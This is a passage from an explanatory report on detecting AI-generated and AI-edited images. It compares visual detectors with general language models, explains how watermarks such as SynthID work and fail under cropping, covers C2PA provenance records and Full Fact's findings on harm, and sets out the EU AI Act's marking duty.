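| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Language models trained for image forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model | 60% | 2% | 79% |

If 100 of 1,000 pictures were fake, the average visual detector would, at these rates, catch 28 of them and wrongly flag 104 genuine photographs. Gemini would catch 60 and wrongly flag 14.

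The general models did better than the specialists, as they had in the test of robot failures, and probably for the same reason. One visual detector averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight older benchmarks, but only 61% on these pictures. At least three quarters of the 24 systems accepted the same 222 fakes, or 37% of the total.

Detectors also become less effective over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several systems on about 10,900 AI-generated pictures from X's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, and an equal number of authentic pictures. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of AI-generated pictures detected fell for every system, while false alarms stayed about the same. A verdict of "no traces found" therefore becomes less informative as generators improve, unless developers keep retraining the detector.

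Detectors can do much better when they have been trained on the generator's output. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested a commercial detector from the company Hive on 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The detector caught 84% of them and raised no false alarms on 200 photographs. Hive had probably trained it on pictures from this generator, since it identified GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source for 117 of the 168 it caught. The photographs were at least twelve years old, which may have made them easier to distinguish from new AI pictures.

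A detector's verdict alone can mislead a supervising model. Community Forensics, an open detector in the same study, caught only 7.5% of 2,000 AI pictures at its usual cut-off. Its scores did separate the AI pictures from the photographs, but nearly all the scores were far below the cut-off. A general model that received only the verdict "not AI" could not use that difference. It would need the score and, for comparison, the scores that recent pictures of known origin usually get.

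### What general models see that detectors don't

A general model can check a picture against information about the event. When Yu and colleagues showed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames, it flagged the picture because the sign had survived the wildfire and the letters and flames looked irregular. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right.

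Captions help in the same way. For 126 of the fakes, the researchers had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average catch rate by 5 percentage points, probably because they no longer had to process text and buttons, but it lowered the general models' catch rate by about 13 points. On 12 posts, cropping removed both the text of the claim and a visible sign of AI generation, such as the logo of OpenAI's video generator Sora. The general models' catch rate on these posts fell by 45 points.

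One post had a picture with a caption describing several cricketers together at a final. GPT rejected the picture, citing doubt that they had all been there, but accepted it without the caption. So a general model that calls a visual detector should probably send it only the cropped picture and use the whole post for its own judgement.

Almost every system did poorly at detecting small edits to genuine photographs. Yu and colleagues paired 20 edited photographs with their originals, and counted a pair as correct only if a system rejected the edit and accepted the original. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both. All 24 systems failed on a pair in which AI had removed two parked vehicles. The edited photograph had served as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard.

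AI edits to real photographs can be cruel as well as deceptive. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes Facebook posts that showed the British politician Nigel Farage at the bedside of a terminally ill child. Someone had used AI to add Farage to a genuine photograph of the child, who had died some months before the posts appeared.

### Putting a detector and a general model together

Yu and colleagues also tested pairs of systems, flagging a picture as fake if either system did. B-Free, one of the best detectors, caught 79 (33%) of the 240 fakes that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed. It caught a similar share of all the fakes (36%), so its misses were almost independent of Gemini's. The language models in earlier sections, by contrast, shared many of their errors.

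From these counts, the pair's catch rate would be 73%, compared with 60% for Gemini alone. Gemini wrongly flagged 10 photographs and B-Free 20, so together they would wrongly flag at most 30 of the 638. Balanced accuracy would rise from 79% to at least 84%. But adding a visual detector to a general model improved balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 combinations, because many detectors added too many false alarms.

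Ali tried a stricter rule with five signals, namely four detectors and a watermark check, on 200 AI pictures and 200 photographs:

| Signals required | AI pictures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2.0% |
| At least three | 69.0% | 0% |

Requiring two signals caught 15 more AI pictures than Hive's detector alone, but it also raised four false alarms, while Hive raised none. Ali works on forensic evidence, where wrongly dismissing a genuine photograph can do great harm, so an investigator might still prefer Hive's result.

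Both studies combined the verdicts with a fixed rule. Neither tested a general model that calls a detector, reads its output and decides whether to accept it. Such a model might use its knowledge of the event to overrule a false alarm, but it might also defer to the detector, as agents deferred to their tools in the experiments with planted errors.

### How a watermark works, and why it can fail

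Google's watermark, SynthID, changes a picture in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can find. A much simpler watermark shows the principle. The generator makes some pixels one unit brighter and the others one unit darker, following a secret pattern. The detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the results. The average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative values nearly cancel.

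The more pixels there are, the less this average varies by chance. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, and there are N of them, the strength of the signal in standard deviations is

z = √N / σ

With 90,000 pixels and σ = 50, z is 300/50, or 6. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area leaves 22,500 pixels and halves z to 3. The detector's success then depends on where its developers set the threshold:

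| Threshold | Unmarked pictures flagged | Whole marked pictures caught | Cropped marked pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 98% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 69% |

The lower threshold catches many more cropped pictures but causes nearly 200 times as many false alarms. Real watermarks are more sophisticated but have the same trade-off.

Meta's watermark, Content Seal, seems to have trouble with cropping. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's public detector on 40 pictures from Meta's image generator. According to AI or Not (2026), a company that sells a competing detector, Meta's tool recognised all 40 originals but only 45% of them after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту* reports Google's claim that SynthID survives cropping, filters and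 compression, but none of these tests checked that claim.

A program that looks for a deliberate watermark can probably still raise false alarms, though Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* assumes it can't. In October 2026, Full Fact found five apparently genuine photographs, posted by British politicians, that Google's SynthID Detector classified as "made or edited with Google AI". All five politicians or their staff denied using AI. For one photograph, a version of the tool for journalists located the watermark in a patch of grass near an MP's guide dog. Full Fact calls these likely false alarms, but it can't rule out that software made small AI edits without the owners' knowledge.

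Google changed the tool so that it answered "Unsure" for all five. The tool then flagged a sixth photograph, from an MP who also denied using AI. Full Fact did not try to measure the false-alarm rate, and says the detector has correctly identified many AI pictures. Google pointed out that false alarms become more likely when people check pictures they have no reason to suspect. Even at a rate of 0.1%, checking 5,000 genuine photographs would produce about five false alarms.

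### What a missing watermark means

SynthID Detector can find marks only from companies that use SynthID, which so far include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so it misses pictures from Meta's generator. Engadget also reports a limit of around ten checks a day, which is supposed to stop people from using the detector to learn how to remove the mark. That limit would make the public website of little use to a chatbot with millions of users.

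Ali's test shows how much a watermark checker's results depend on when a company starts marking its pictures. OpenAI's checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the 200 AI pictures and in none of the photographs. All 36 were posted on or after 25 April 2026, about a month before OpenAI announced the watermark. The checker found it in 65% of the pictures posted since 25 April (36 of 55).

Suppose a suspicious picture has an even chance of being AI-generated, and the detector never raises false alarms. If w is the share of AI pictures with a detectable mark, then after the detector finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-generated is

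(1 − w) / (2 − w)

If 18% of generated pictures carry a watermark, as in the whole sample, finding no watermark lowers the chance that a picture is generated only from 50% to 45%. If 65% carry one, the chance falls to 26%. Even at 65%, a chatbot that treats a missing watermark as proof that a picture is genuine would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Signed records of origin

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a record to a file. The camera or program that creates a picture records how it was made and adds a digital signature, calculated from the record and the picture with a secret key. Anyone can later check whether the record or the picture has changed. Editing programs can add their own signed entries.

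A valid record can be stronger evidence than a forensic score because it can identify the camera that took a picture or show that a generator made it. If the record includes a time and place, it can also expose a false caption, which watermarks and forensic detectors can't do. But it doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, since a camera can photograph a screen or a staged event.

The record is also easy to lose. Ali found no record on the 200 AI pictures because X deletes such data when people upload a file. The Conversation's *Google SynthID* (2025) warns that converting a file to another format can remove it too. For now, people can infer almost nothing from the lack of a record on a picture from social media.

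Most pictures lack such a record, so checking a caption usually means finding an earlier copy of the picture or another view of the same place. A general model with web search could do this, but ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire shows that the model also has to check that the picture it finds really matches.

### How much of it is harmful?

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. According to Gulf Today, Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. Some of the increase could come from better detection, since Full Fact's staff have had access to SynthID Detector for about a year.

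For its report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to assess 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged 94 items (84%) to be substantively false or misleading and the other 18 to be only narrowly inaccurate. They also found that 46 items (41%) could cause or contribute to specific harm, such as social unrest, abuse, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential.

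The researchers estimated potential harm with a model of how misinformation affects people and did not measure actual harm. They also did not choose the items to represent all AI-generated misinformation, so the 41% may not apply more widely. But the study does show a limit of any test for AI involvement. Even a perfect detector would flag the 66 fairly harmless items along with the 46 others, so someone would still have to judge which false claims matter.

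In October 2025, the Conservative MP George Freeman was alarmed by a fake video that seemed to show him defecting to another party. Luck's *Democracy in the age of deepfakes* reports that police told Freeman the video was not illegal. Mark Frankel of Full Fact explained that nobody in the UK has to remove or label such a video unless it involves a crime.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires both marks and labels. Companies that provide generative AI systems must add marks that software can detect to the images, video, audio and text these systems produce. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

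The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. A C2PA record alone would have trouble meeting the robustness standard because uploading a file can easily delete the record. Following a voluntary code of practice is one accepted way for companies to comply.

Businesses and professionals who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, and that nobody has to label material from before 2 August. Companies outside the EU must comply if people in the EU use their systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

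If most companies comply, a missing mark will become better evidence that a picture is genuine. It will never be conclusive, because older fakes will keep circulating, people can remove marks, and some developers will ignore the law. The marking duty also doesn't address genuine photographs with false captions.
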